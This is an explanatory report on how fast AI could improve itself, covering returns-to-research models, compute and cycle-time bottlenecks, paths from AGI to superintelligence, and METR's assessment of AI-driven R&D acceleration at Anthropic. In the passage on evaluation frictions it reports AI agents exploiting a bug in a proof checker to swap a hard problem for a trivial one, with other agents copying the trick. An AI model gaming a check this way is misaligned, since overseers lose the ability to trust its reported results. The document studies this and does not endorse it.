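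In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* (2025), Davidson and Thomas Houlden modelled the stage after full automation, holding the number of chips constant. Their result depends on how much research speeds up when it is automated, on the returns ratio and on how far algorithms can improve. They estimated about a 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress would happen in less than one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years would. Patel's forecast of six years' progress in one year is faster than their median but not extreme.

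According to Tadepalli, they used a central value of 1.2 for *r* and a range from 0.4 to 3.6. If the first doubling took 4 months and researchers never duplicated each other's work, ten doublings would take 10 months with an *r* of 3.6, 25 months with 1.2, and about 6,000 years with 0.4.

The distance to the limit is just as uncertain. One author wrote in a comment on *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* that the estimates came from asking various people how far efficiency could improve beyond the brain's level. Replying to a critic, the author agreed that the true uncertainty was far greater than the simulation allowed for, and that a wider range would give more weight to very dramatic explosions. The 20% figure is therefore best read as a rough minimum, given the paper's other assumptions.

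### A test for today's mix of people and AI

The condition that *r* must be above 1 applies once AI does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues derive a more general condition that also works while people do much of it. Their method uses elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage by which an output changes when an input rises by 1%. Progress sustains its own acceleration if the product of the following three quantities is above 1:

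- the returns ratio *r*;
- the elasticity of total research effort with respect to AI capability;
- the elasticity of AI capability with respect to algorithmic efficiency.

Multiplying the last two gives the percentage by which research effort rises when algorithms become 1% more efficient. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, as in L = C · A, that figure is 1% and the condition becomes *r* > 1. While AI does only part of the research, the figure will usually be lower, so a loop that would sustain itself after full automation may not do so yet.

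Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research organisation Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. They take *r* to be about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year. Across past models, each extra point on the index has required roughly 15% more effective computing power, which can come from more chips or better algorithms. If *r* is 1, research effort has to grow as fast as efficiency to keep progress steady. Each extra point must therefore raise research productivity by at least 15% for the loop to sustain itself.

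Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released with its first coding agent in February 2025. At that time there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers more productive. By spring 2026, Anthropic's staff said in a survey that AI made them about four times as productive. That is a gain of 9% per point, compounded, well below the 15% threshold. To reach it, they would have needed to become about nine times as productive.

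Cunningham and colleagues think the true gain is probably below 9%, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them and because labour is only one part of research. But changing some of the inputs would change the conclusion. Only the first row of the table below comes from their calibration, and each of the other rows changes one input.

| Assumption | Gain needed per point | Estimated gain per point |
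|---|---|---|
| Calibration by Cunningham and colleagues | 15% | 9% |
| Efficiency improves 10-fold a year, not 3-fold | 7% | 9% |
| Research effort grows 6-fold a year, not 3-fold | 25% | 9% |
| AI makes staff 2 times as productive, not 4 times | 15% | 4% |
| Productivity rose 1.2-fold over the first 8 points and reached 4-fold after 16 | 15% | 16% over the last 8 points |

The 10-fold figure is a serious possibility. Cunningham and colleagues list it among the published estimates for all the methods used in an AI system, while their 3-fold figure covers only the first phase of training. If the 10-fold figure is right, the loop may already be sustaining itself. But research effort may now be growing much faster than threefold a year. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run coding models had risen 100-fold in six months. If capabilities have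 not risen in proportion, *r* is lower than the calibration assumes and the threshold is higher.

The last row matters because 9% is an average over more than a year. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has been rising, just as the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. If so, the average could stay below the threshold for some time after the latest models pass it. They therefore conclude that self-sustaining acceleration has probably not begun but could begin soon. Repeated measurements of how much each new model adds to research productivity would settle this better than a single survey.

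Naam estimated that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. The calibration with a fourfold productivity gain implies that it would have to be less than twice as strong. Much of the difference may come from assumptions about how much AI raises productivity. Respondents to a METR survey of technical workers estimated gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Spread over the same 16 points, those gains imply that the loop would have to be three and a half to seven times stronger, which overlaps with Naam's range.

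Passing the threshold would not guarantee a long acceleration either. AI might greatly improve one part of the training process but do little for the rest. Suppose two parts each account for half the cost of training, and AI makes one of them 100 times cheaper. The total cost then falls by only about half, and the other part makes up nearly all of what remains. Cunningham and colleagues call such short-lived accelerations "growth spurts". Some parts also have little room for improvement. If a program already uses a chip at 50% of its capacity, no improvement can make it more than twice as fast.

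### Burtsev's reproduction number

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, reaches a similar condition in a different way, using a number like the reproduction number of an epidemic, which is the average number of people each infected person infects. To calculate it, Burtsev takes how strongly an improvement in AI raises the productivity of later research, multiplies this by the fraction of the gain that survives testing, training and deployment, and divides by the rate at which research gets harder. If the result is above 1, small improvements lead to larger ones in later generations of AI, while if it is below 1, their effect dies away.

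In the basic model, hiring more researchers or buying more chips speeds up progress without changing this number. Rapid progress is therefore poor evidence that the loop sustains itself. When the number has just passed 1, progress may also look ordinary for a while because the extra growth starts small.

In Burtsev's illustrative scenarios, AGI would arrive in 2050 and superintelligence 72 years later if there were no RSI. Weak feedback, with a reproduction number that never reaches 1, cuts the interval to 53 years. Somewhat stronger feedback cuts it to 12 years, even though the number rises only slightly above 1 and drops back well before AGI. The two strongest cases cut it to 2.7 years and about five months. Burtsev chose both the strength of the feedback and the positions of AGI and superintelligence on the capability scale, so these figures are not forecasts. They show that the interval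 can shrink by almost two decades without self-sustaining acceleration, and that it can remain long even if acceleration briefly becomes self-sustaining.

The model also allows for several developers who learn from one another. Each company's own number can be below 1 while the industry's number is above 1, because an advance at one company helps the others and some of the benefit comes back to it. Estimates based on a single company could therefore miss an acceleration across the industry.

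### Efficiency and capability

Jones's equation treats research labour as a single quantity, so enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli objects that this is implausible for AI research. Alec Radford led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models, and no number of first-year computer science students would do better work. Naam makes a similar point about running more copies of an AI.

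Tadepalli therefore separates two kinds of progress. *Capability* is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do at all. *Efficiency* is the amount of useful work it does on those tasks with a given amount of computing power. Unlike in everyday usage, efficiency here includes doing the same task better. Acceleration can sustain itself only if both improve fast enough, and the slower one limits the pace.

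If only efficiency improves, AI does its tasks faster, but the tasks that people still have to do limit the overall pace. If only capability improves, AI can do more kinds of work, but the company has to spread the same amount of AI labour over all of them, because the AI workforce grows only when better algorithms let the chips run more AI researchers. That growth has the same effect on research as population growth has on an economy.

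Tadepalli calculates a returns ratio for each kind of progress. Efficiency grew about 2.5 times a year, according to the pooled estimate, while the staff of leading laboratories grew about 2.4 times. Dividing the logarithms of these growth rates gives a ratio of 1.07, barely above the threshold.

Capability is harder to measure because nobody has a full list of AI research tasks. Tadepalli estimates it from METR's measurements of how long a task AI can complete and the distribution of task lengths in METR's test set. By this estimate, each doubling of the task length AI can complete automates about 60% of the research work still left to people. Software accounts for a little under half of the historical growth in task length, and more computing power accounts for the rest. Counting only the software share, Tadepalli gets a capability ratio of 3.45.

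This is much higher than the efficiency ratio because people can concentrate on whatever AI cannot yet do. Under Tadepalli's central assumptions, automating half of all research tasks would allow up to 6 times as much research, and automating 90% would allow up to about 370 times as much. A company could approach these ceilings only with almost unlimited AI labour, so efficiency then becomes the main constraint. The estimate weakens Narayanan's argument that people will remain the bottleneck, but only if task length is a good guide to what AI can do. For example, an AI that can write code for a week may still be unable to decide which line of research to drop, even if that decision takes an expert five minutes.

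To allow for errors in the data, Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with different values for each input.

| Result | Share of simulations |
|---|---|
| Both ratios above 1, so progress keeps accelerating | 49% |
| Only capability fast enough | 37% |
| Only efficiency fast enough | 7% |
| Neither fast enough | 7% |

When the inputs cover the range of published evidence, 49% of simulations produce an intelligence explosion. Tadepalli warns against reading this share as the probability that one will happen. The finding that efficiency is the more likely constraint is more robust, because the efficiency ratio was the lower of the two ratios in 80% of simulations.

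The most important unknown was how fast efficiency is improving. None of the simulations in the fifth with the slowest improvement led to self-sustaining acceleration, compared with 85% in the fifth with the fastest. Tadepalli pools four estimates, which range from 9% a year to a little over threefold a year. The lowest counts only improvements that help small models as much as large ones. Tadepalli gives most weight to the highest, which is based on the falling price of running AI at a fixed level of performance. Cunningham and colleagues use a different model, but a higher estimate of efficiency growth could also reverse their conclusion. AI companies could narrow the range considerably by publishing how much computing power their recent models used.

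Tadepalli's model leaves out factors that could change the answer. In the model, people always keep some share of the research tasks, so it does not cover full automation. An AI with far better research taste than any person counts only as a more efficient one, though Kokotajlo and Lifland expect much of the acceleration to come from such an AI. The model also includes the chips that run AI researchers but not the chips they need for experiments, so a company could meet both of Tadepalli's conditions and still have millions of AI researchers waiting for results.

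## What could slow the loop: computing power, time per cycle and skills beyond AI research

When the returns ratio is above 1, progress accelerates if researchers are all the loop needs. But automated researchers would also need chips to test their ideas and time to train and check each new system. Their skill at AI research would then have to lead to skill at everything else. A shortfall in any of these could lengthen the time from AGI to superintelligence, even if AI did all the research.

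### A hundred times more researchers and no more experiments

If a laboratory gets 100 times as many researchers but no extra computing power for experiments, the benefit depends on how well thinking can replace experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). If σ is above 1, researchers and experiments are *substitutes*, and careful thought can take the place of many tests. If σ is below 1, they are *complements*, and extra researchers soon add little without more experiments, just as extra bakers add little without more ovens.

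Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, calculate research effort *F* from research computing power *K* and research labour *L*:

F = (γ · K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) · L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

The weight γ (gamma) reflects the importance of computing power. At σ = 1 the formula becomes K^γ · L^(1−γ). In the table, both inputs have equal weight and computing power is fixed.

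| σ | Research effort with 100 times the researchers | Research effort with 1 million times the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 (substitutes) | 35 times | 320,000 times |
| 1 | 10 times | 1,000 times |
| 0.5 (complements) | 1.98 times | 2 times |
| 0 (perfect complements) | 1 time (no gain) | 1 time (no gain) |

When σ is below 1, research effort has a limit that adding researchers cannot raise. Progress could then keep accelerating only if ideas became easier to find as the field advanced. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, because human researchers alone could then have set off an explosion. If σ is above 1, the usual condition applies, which is that the returns ratio has to exceed 1. If σ is exactly 1 and the weights are equal, the ratio has to exceed 2.

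A ceiling on research effort can still be high. Aschenbrenner assumed that about a million times more research labour would make progress ten times faster, which corresponds to a σ of about 0.77 in this formula. His forecast therefore already treats researchers and experiments as complements. But ideas keep getting harder to find after effort reaches its ceiling, so the tenfold pace would fade during the year unless researchers also learned more from each experiment.

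### Why two measurements disagree

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. This parameter measures how much more computing power a company buys per employee when computing power gets cheaper relative to wages. Their estimate was 2.58, which implies that computing power and researchers are strong substitutes.

Whitfill and Wu then allowed for the growth of the largest models. A test on a tiny model may reveal little about a huge one, so they counted experiments near the size of the best current models instead of raw computing power. With this measure, they estimated σ at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, adding researchers achieves nothing unless the number of experiments also increases.

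The same records can support both answers. Suppose the price of a calculation halves in a year, while the largest model comes to need four times as many calculations. An experiment on a model that large now costs twice as much. Wages rise by 20%, and the company spends a larger share of its budget on computing. If we measure computing in calculations, it became cheaper and the company switched to it, as it would if computing were a substitute for researchers. If we measure it in large experiments, it became more expensive and the company still spent a larger share on it, which suggests that researchers could not do without it.

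The data are too weak to decide between the two estimates. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing power, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much for research as for training. They warn that the second estimate could be "badly wrong" if this ratio changed. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the ratio was much higher at OpenAI in 2024, with experiments taking about 90% of research and development computing power and final training runs 10%. The first estimate is also fragile, because using another measure of computing prices lowers it to 0.89, below the threshold.

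Cunningham and colleagues call the evidence inconclusive. They suggest that laboratories could easily improve it by asking their managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

Much depends on whether small experiments can predict the results of large ones. If AI systems doing research became better than people at making these predictions, they could run many more useful experiments on the same chips. Whitfill and Wu point out that more efficient algorithms would not have the same effect, because they improve the experiments and the largest models equally, so the number of near-frontier experiments stays the same. Aschenbrenner's argument that every gain in efficiency frees chips for more experiments therefore works for experiments at a fixed level of capability, but not for those that have to keep up with the best models.

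### Algorithms that pay off only at large scale

A widely cited estimate is that better algorithms made training language models 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. To investigate the sources of this gain, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, removed improvements from a small modern model and measured how much more computing power it then needed to reach the same score. Together, the improvements they tested, including the switch from an older design called the LSTM to the transformer, made training only 7.9 times more efficient. Including published estimates for other improvements raised the total to about 76 times.

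Most of the missing gain appeared in experiments that varied the scale of training. The transformer was about 8 times as efficient as the LSTM at reaching an easy target and 29 times as efficient at reaching a harder one. Extrapolating to 2023 training budgets gives a factor of 352. A better balance between model size and training data, which also matters more at large scale, contributes another factor of 3.7. Together these two changes multiply efficiency by about 1,300, while everything else in the reconstruction multiplies it by only 2.6.

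Some apparent progress in algorithms therefore comes from having more chips. For example, many recent transformers use a "mixture of experts", which activates only part of the model for each word. If the training budget keeps growing, the efficiency of these models relative to the LSTM rises by about 63% a year, but they stay about twice as efficient as ordinary transformers. Companies gained more from the transformer each year because they kept training larger models. If the number of chips stopped growing, this part of the gain would stop, so a returns ratio estimated from past progress may be too high for a fixed stock of chips.

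The finding also weakens Aschenbrenner's case for testing ideas on small models. A small test would have shown that the transformer was better, but it would have understated the eventual advantage by a factor of more than 40. Researchers who rely on small tests might also reject a method that does worse on small models but better on large ones.

These figures are uncertain. The largest transformer in the experiments had only 29 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, so the 2023 figures are long extrapolations. Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on training data or on methods introduced after 2023, and they think better tuning might have helped the LSTM.

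Another reply, from Cunningham and colleagues, is that companies may have found methods that work best at large scale because they expected to have more chips every year. AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips would have strong reason to look for methods that get more out of small training runs, as university laboratories already do, but nobody knows how much improvement they would find.

The world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year, according to an Epoch AI estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues. At that rate, a laboratory that kept its share would have 100 times as much in just under four years. So even if the need for experiments limited progress, it would probably stretch the time from AGI to superintelligence to several years, not halt progress permanently. The time would be longer if training runs grew as fast as the supply of chips, because the number of near-frontier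 experiments would not increase.

### Weak links

Parts of research other than experiments could also hold back the rest. Economists call the slowest tasks "weak links" when they limit the output of a whole process. Tadepalli builds this into his model by treating research tasks as complements. If AI does a share *α* of the tasks with unlimited speed and people concentrate on the others, research effort can rise to at most (1 ÷ (1 − α))^(1 ÷ (1 − σ)) times the human-only level. Here σ now measures how well extra work on one task makes up for too little work on another.

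| Share of tasks automated | Ceiling at σ = 0 | Ceiling at σ = 0.3 | Ceiling at σ = 0.61 (Tadepalli's value) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 2.7 times | 5.9 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 27 times | 370 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 720 times | 130,000 times |

At σ = 0, the slowest task sets the pace. With 90% of the tasks automated, research goes ten times faster, only because people can spend all their time on the remaining 10%. At Tadepalli's value, the same degree of automation allows 37 times as much research as at σ = 0. The weak-link argument therefore rules out a large acceleration only if σ is low or if a substantial part of research remains hard to automate for a long time.

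An experiment by METR, described by Cunningham and colleagues, gives some idea of what might slow self-improvement. AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. They found cheap improvements at first, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending. The returns to spending on human labour fell much more slowly. The agents' results come from a single run published in July 2026, so newer models may already do better.

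### Why growth cannot become infinite in fixed steps

Even a laboratory with plenty of chips and no weak links would need time to turn one AI system into the next. Jones's equation leaves out this time, and whenever AI research accelerates in the equation, efficiency becomes infinite at a fixed date (a vertical asymptote).

Ord showed in August 2026 that growth can keep accelerating without reaching infinity in a finite time. His example is dA/dt = A · log A. The percentage growth rate is log A, which rises as A rises, so growth is faster than exponential. But the time needed to reach a given level of A depends on log(log A), which has no upper limit, so A would take forever to reach infinity.

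Under this equation, *A* always takes the same time to square itself. If it takes a year to go from 10 to 100, it takes another year to reach 10,000 and a third to reach 100 million. Ord suggests that such growth could arise if AI researchers borrow ideas from one another. Each might then become slightly more productive as their number grows, in proportion to the logarithm of that number. He admits that this requires a delicate balance, which diminishing returns could easily upset.

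The balance matters much less once a model treats the loop as a series of separate steps. Ord compares the loop to a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, the sound gets louder in steps of about a tenth of a second. Steps that short hardly matter, but an AI company may need months for each step of its loop.

Capability is still finite after any finite number of steps, however large each gain is, so reaching infinity by a fixed date would take infinitely many steps before that date. Ord proves that this type of growth requires only that the generation times add up to a finite total and that capability increase without limit.

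Capability can grow without limit in a finite time only if the cycle times add up to a finite total. If the cycles take 12 months, then 6, 4, 3 and so on, the total is infinite, so there is no vertical asymptote even if every cycle multiplies capability by an astronomical number. If the times shrink only slightly faster, with the nth cycle's length proportional to 1/n^1.01 instead of 1/n, the total is finite. Even small, shrinking gains can then produce an asymptote, as long as they add up without limit.

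Ord points out that capability would never reach an asymptote if it grew by 10% in one month, 20% in the next, 30% in the third and so on forever. Observers could easily misread the first few months of such growth as a sign that an asymptote was coming.

### What sets the minimum time per cycle

Ord thinks it very unlikely that the time per cycle can shrink towards zero. Some cycles take seconds, such as those that improve the software that surrounds a model and gives it tools, but he expects these improvements to run out quickly if the model itself stays the same. Designing a better method for the main phase of training takes months. Replacing the light-based process that prints the most advanced chips could take decades.

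In a hypothetical 12-month cycle, design, coding and small experiments take 9 months at first, and each new AI does them twice as fast as the last. The final training run and testing take 3 months every time.

| | With 3 months fixed | If the whole cycle halves |
|---|---|---|
| First cycle | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second cycle | 7.5 months | 6 months |
| Third cycle | 5.3 months | 3 months |
| Fifth cycle | 3.6 months | 0.75 months |
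| Tenth cycle | 3.0 months | 17 hours |
| All ten cycles | 48 months | 24 months |

When part of each cycle takes a fixed amount of time, the company soon settles at about four cycles a year. If each cycle doubles capability, growth speeds up at first and then becomes exponential, with capability rising 16-fold a year. Ord finds this pattern plausible and expects growth to level off later, as room for improvement runs out.

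A minimum generation time doesn't rule out going from AGI to superintelligence in one year, but each system would have to improve greatly on the last. With four cycles a year, each cycle would need to make algorithms 18 times more efficient to reach Aschenbrenner's 100,000-fold improvement in one year. That is two and a half years of progress at the rate he estimates.

A company can shorten a training run by using a better algorithm, a smaller model or more chips. A smaller model is somewhat less capable, and each added chip helps less than the one before because the chips have to exchange data during training. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, note that moving data can end up taking longer than the calculations. A company could also keep improving an existing model instead of training each new one from scratch, but it would still have to test whether the changes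 worked.

Testing may be the hardest part to shorten. It takes a week to see whether an AI can manage a week-long project, unless the AI works faster or a shorter test predicts the result. A company could skip some tests, but any fault it missed might affect every later system. Ord suggests governments might require leading laboratories to report their generation times.

### Narrow and broad capability

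If none of this slows the loop much, AI could become extremely good at improving AI while remaining mediocre at medicine, law or management. The loop needs only what Cunningham and colleagues call *narrow* capability, the skill of finding better algorithms. They distinguish this from *broad* capability, the skills that matter in the rest of the economy.

Broad capability also grows faster only if each improvement in algorithms keeps helping enough with work outside AI research. Suppose each doubling of algorithmic efficiency makes algorithms improve 20% faster but adds 30% less to the AI's skill at medicine than the doubling before. Medical skill then grows 16% more slowly after each doubling (1.2 × 0.7 = 0.84), even though AI research is accelerating.

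Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one. They expect it mainly in software, games, mathematics and other fields where AI can easily check its results. Even within AI research, they expect the largest gains in work that is easy to test, such as making models run faster, and smaller gains in designing new types of model.

Measures of progress could fail to show the difference. The length of task that AI can complete, as METR measures it, could in theory become infinite. Ord explains that this would only mean that AI did the kinds of task in the test with perfect reliability. It might still be unable to learn on the job or from a few examples.

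The strongest reply is that narrow progress could suddenly become broad. An AI that searches only for higher test scores might discover a way to learn from very little data or to keep learning while people use it. Patel relies on this possibility when he argues that better learning methods help with everything. Cunningham and colleagues accept that such a discovery is possible, but their model does not estimate when it might happen. Even after a long period of narrow progress, forecasters could not safely assume that an AI struggling with medicine would keep struggling.

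### Seven frictions

In June 2026, Genewein and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a report on the step from AGI to superintelligence. They define AGI as a system with roughly the ability of a median person. They define superintelligence as a system that would outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years with 2010 technology, and would do so in a tenth of the time or less.

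They describe four routes, which AI developers could follow at the same time: more computing power and data, new types of AI, large groups of cooperating AI systems, and RSI. They also list seven frictions and what might overcome each.

| Friction | How it could slow progress | What might overcome it |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Developers run out of good training data. | Simulations, AI-made data and methods that need less data |
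| Money and resources | Chips, energy and investment cannot keep growing fast enough. | Income from AI and greater efficiency |
| Limits of today's methods | Large neural networks are not enough. | New types of AI, which AI may help to find |
| Harder research | The easy discoveries run out. | More numerous and more capable AI researchers |
| Abstraction | AI reuses human concepts but cannot form new ones. | Learning from direct interaction with the world, or large groups of AI systems |
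| Evaluation | Nobody can reliably score abilities beyond the human level. | AI that helps to build tests and judge results |
| Deliberate slowdown | Accidents or public opposition lead to limits on AI. | Economic pressure and international competition |

Genewein and colleagues do not estimate how much delay each friction would cause, and call this an open research question. They think the increasing difficulty of research may be only a minor friction. Keeping chip performance growing at its historical rate takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. Training that many people takes years, but a company could run 20 times as many AI researchers within hours by taking chips from other work. This argument is convincing for the thinking part of research, but if the chips come from the company's experiments, the extra researchers will have fewer results to work with.

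The abstraction problem is more speculative. Genewein and colleagues imagine a modern model trained only on scientific knowledge from before Newton. They think such a model would be very unlikely to work out general relativity, because it would lack concepts such as universal gravitation. Patel proposes almost the same experiment as a target for future AI researchers. Until someone runs it, the example illustrates a possible limit on AI but is not evidence of one.

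The evidence for the evaluation problem is better. In one study, a group of AI agents tried to prove mathematical conjectures, and a program checked their proofs. One agent found a bug in the checker that let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one. Other agents copied the trick, though some objected and tried to alert the organisers. Mathematics is among the easiest subjects to check automatically, so cheating would probably be harder to detect in business or politics.

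A deliberate slowdown depends on people's choices, so technical models cannot predict it. Cunningham and colleagues cite a count showing that local opposition ended at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Such opposition would matter most if the loop needs many more chips, and much less if better software is enough.

### From SAR to TED-AI to ASI

The AI Futures Project's milestones separate the question of breadth into two steps. To get from SAR, which covers only AI research, to TED-AI, which covers almost every field, several things must be true:

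- The AI researchers find methods that improve learning in general, not only scores on tests of AI research.
- Records, simulations and supervised practice provide enough experience of other fields, or the new methods can manage with much less.
- Developers can recognise good work in fields where no program can check the answer.
- The company has enough chips to train a broader system while its AI researchers continue to run experiments.

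Humans show that the second condition can be met in principle. A doctor or lawyer becomes an expert after a few decades of study and practice, having read far less text than a language model. An AI that learned as efficiently could draw on the records of many experts at once. The main obstacle to TED-AI may therefore be learning efficiency, which AI researchers would be trying to improve. If they succeeded, this step could take months. Otherwise, the company would have to collect data field by field, and progress would depend on how quickly hospitals, courts and businesses shared their records or let AI systems practise.

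The step from TED-AI to ASI has no human precedent, and it requires almost every field to have enough room for improvement beyond the best experts. Developers could no longer rely on experts to supply the right answers. In some subjects, further progress would require new knowledge from physical experiments. Genewein and colleagues point out that a superhuman AI could propose new laws of physics or biological mechanisms at digital speed, but the speed of chemical reactions and biological processes would still limit how fast it could confirm them.

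Running many copies might get around some of these difficulties. Millions of fast copies of a human-level AI could perhaps outperform any human organisation, even if no single copy were better than a good expert. Genewein and colleagues would count this as superintelligence if the group met their standard across virtually all tasks. On that definition, the time from AGI to superintelligence could depend mostly on how long it takes to acquire enough chips and learn to organise the copies. It would be longer on a definition that requires each system to have much better judgement than the best person, because adding copies does not by itself improve any copy's judgement.

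## Evidence from inside AI companies that AI is speeding up AI research

AI companies hold most of the evidence on how much AI already speeds up AI research, and so on whether the self-improvement loop is getting stronger. Anthropic let METR examine some of this evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR guesses that about 80% of the current acceleration is due to AI.

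### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's assessment of Anthropic ran from August 12 to October 29 and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training runs, staff numbers and AI use. Anthropic gave them free use of its models but did not pay them.

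The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other ways of analysing the data gave ratios from 1.1, or almost no acceleration, to 2.9.

When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. METR's overall estimate of about 2 is therefore very uncertain, and METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

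The index also covers mostly tasks with clear answers, where success can overstate how useful a model is. In an earlier study, METR found that software maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written code changes that had passed a standard benchmark's tests. Anthropic's models could be improving twice as fast at tasks with clear answers but more slowly at deciding which research to pursue.

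There is less public evidence for the estimate of AI's share of the acceleration than for the estimate of the pace. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. METR thinks other factors probably played a larger part in late 2025, but that AI now accounts for most of the acceleration. Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for this view.

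Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Mowshowitz thinks METR is implying that its full case is stronger than the one it was allowed to publish. That is possible, but METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Anthropic's motives are mixed. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that the company invited METR in while preparing to sell shares to the public, and that its chief executive called for slower AI development during the assessment. A high estimate could impress investors and also strengthen the case for a slowdown. METR relies on donations and had no such financial interest in the result.

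### Anthropic's threshold of two

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for when AI has "dramatically accelerated" progress. The company reaches it when capabilities improve at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause of the speedup.

In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI had made research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below 2, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low, though it considered a true figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the report's indicators.

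METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The difference between 1.97 and 2 may matter for Anthropic's commitments, but it is far smaller than the uncertainty in the measurements.

### Why doubling progress takes much more than doubling productivity

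Without AI, progress would have been 1.2 times as fast as before, so AI itself accounts for an acceleration of about 1.7 times (2 ÷ 1.2). Lifland and colleagues infer this figure from METR's report and stress that such an acceleration is much more impressive than making employees 1.7 times as productive.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why algorithms have to improve more than twice as fast to double the overall rate of AI progress. Capability grows through better algorithms and more computing power for training. If each normally provides half of the progress, and computing power keeps growing at its usual rate, algorithms have to improve three times as fast to double the overall rate (½ × 3 + ½ = 2). If algorithms normally provide two-thirds, they have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment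 or see the unredacted report.

Improving algorithms takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple formula that gives the two equal weight, the pace of improvement rises with the square root of labour, so tripling the pace without extra chips takes nine times as much labour. The table applies the same calculation to other rates. The lower figures apply if algorithms normally provide two-thirds of progress, and the higher ones if they provide half.

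| Acceleration of overall progress | Speed-up needed in algorithms | Labour uplift needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.45–1.6 times | 2.1–2.6 times |
| 1.7 times | 2.05–2.4 times | 4.2–5.8 times |
| 2 times | 2.5–3 times | 6.3–9 times |
| 3 times | 4–5 times | 16–25 times |

A labour uplift of 1.7 times would make overall progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. If AI caused all of the speed-up in METR's range of 1.3 to 3 times for overall progress, the corresponding labour uplift would be between 2 and 25 times.

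Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the uplift has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. Cotra thinks that after several months of faster progress, doubling the usual pace might take an uplift of about 10, though the figure could be much higher or lower. With an uplift of 10, it is as if each researcher had ten days to work for every day that passes. This is better than giving each researcher nine colleagues, because ten people working together rarely get ten times as much done.

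### How productive have the researchers become?

Anthropic's staff informally report an uplift of about 12x, close to Cotra's estimate and up from about 4x in the spring. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that even a 4x uplift would mean Anthropic was as well off with its AI as it would be with no AI but with every technical employee doing four hours of work in each hour, including meetings and thinking. The author considered this very unlikely.

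There are good reasons to doubt self-reports. METR's (2026) review of Anthropic's February risk report found that the company's staff survey provided little evidence, partly because the sample was small and the answer options were too coarse. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". In the survey of technical workers, respondents estimated gains of 1.4 to 2 times in the value of their work but a median gain of 3 times in speed (METR, 2026). The estimates may differ because people use AI to do many low-value tasks they would otherwise have skipped.

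In the second quarter of 2026, a typical Anthropic engineer added 8 times as much code a day as in 2024, though Anthropic calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. Kwa (2026) argues that it still implies a productivity uplift of more than 2x, provided that the code is as good and as concise as before. For example, if code has a weight of one-third in research output and everything else has a weight of two-thirds, 8 times the code doubles output, because the cube root of 8 is 2. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions and conclusion.

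Experiments avoid some of these problems. METR (2026) reports that software developers in its early-2025 experiment took 19% longer when they used AI. METR thinks AI probably speeds developers up now, but its later data are weak, partly because it is hard to time people who run several agents at once.

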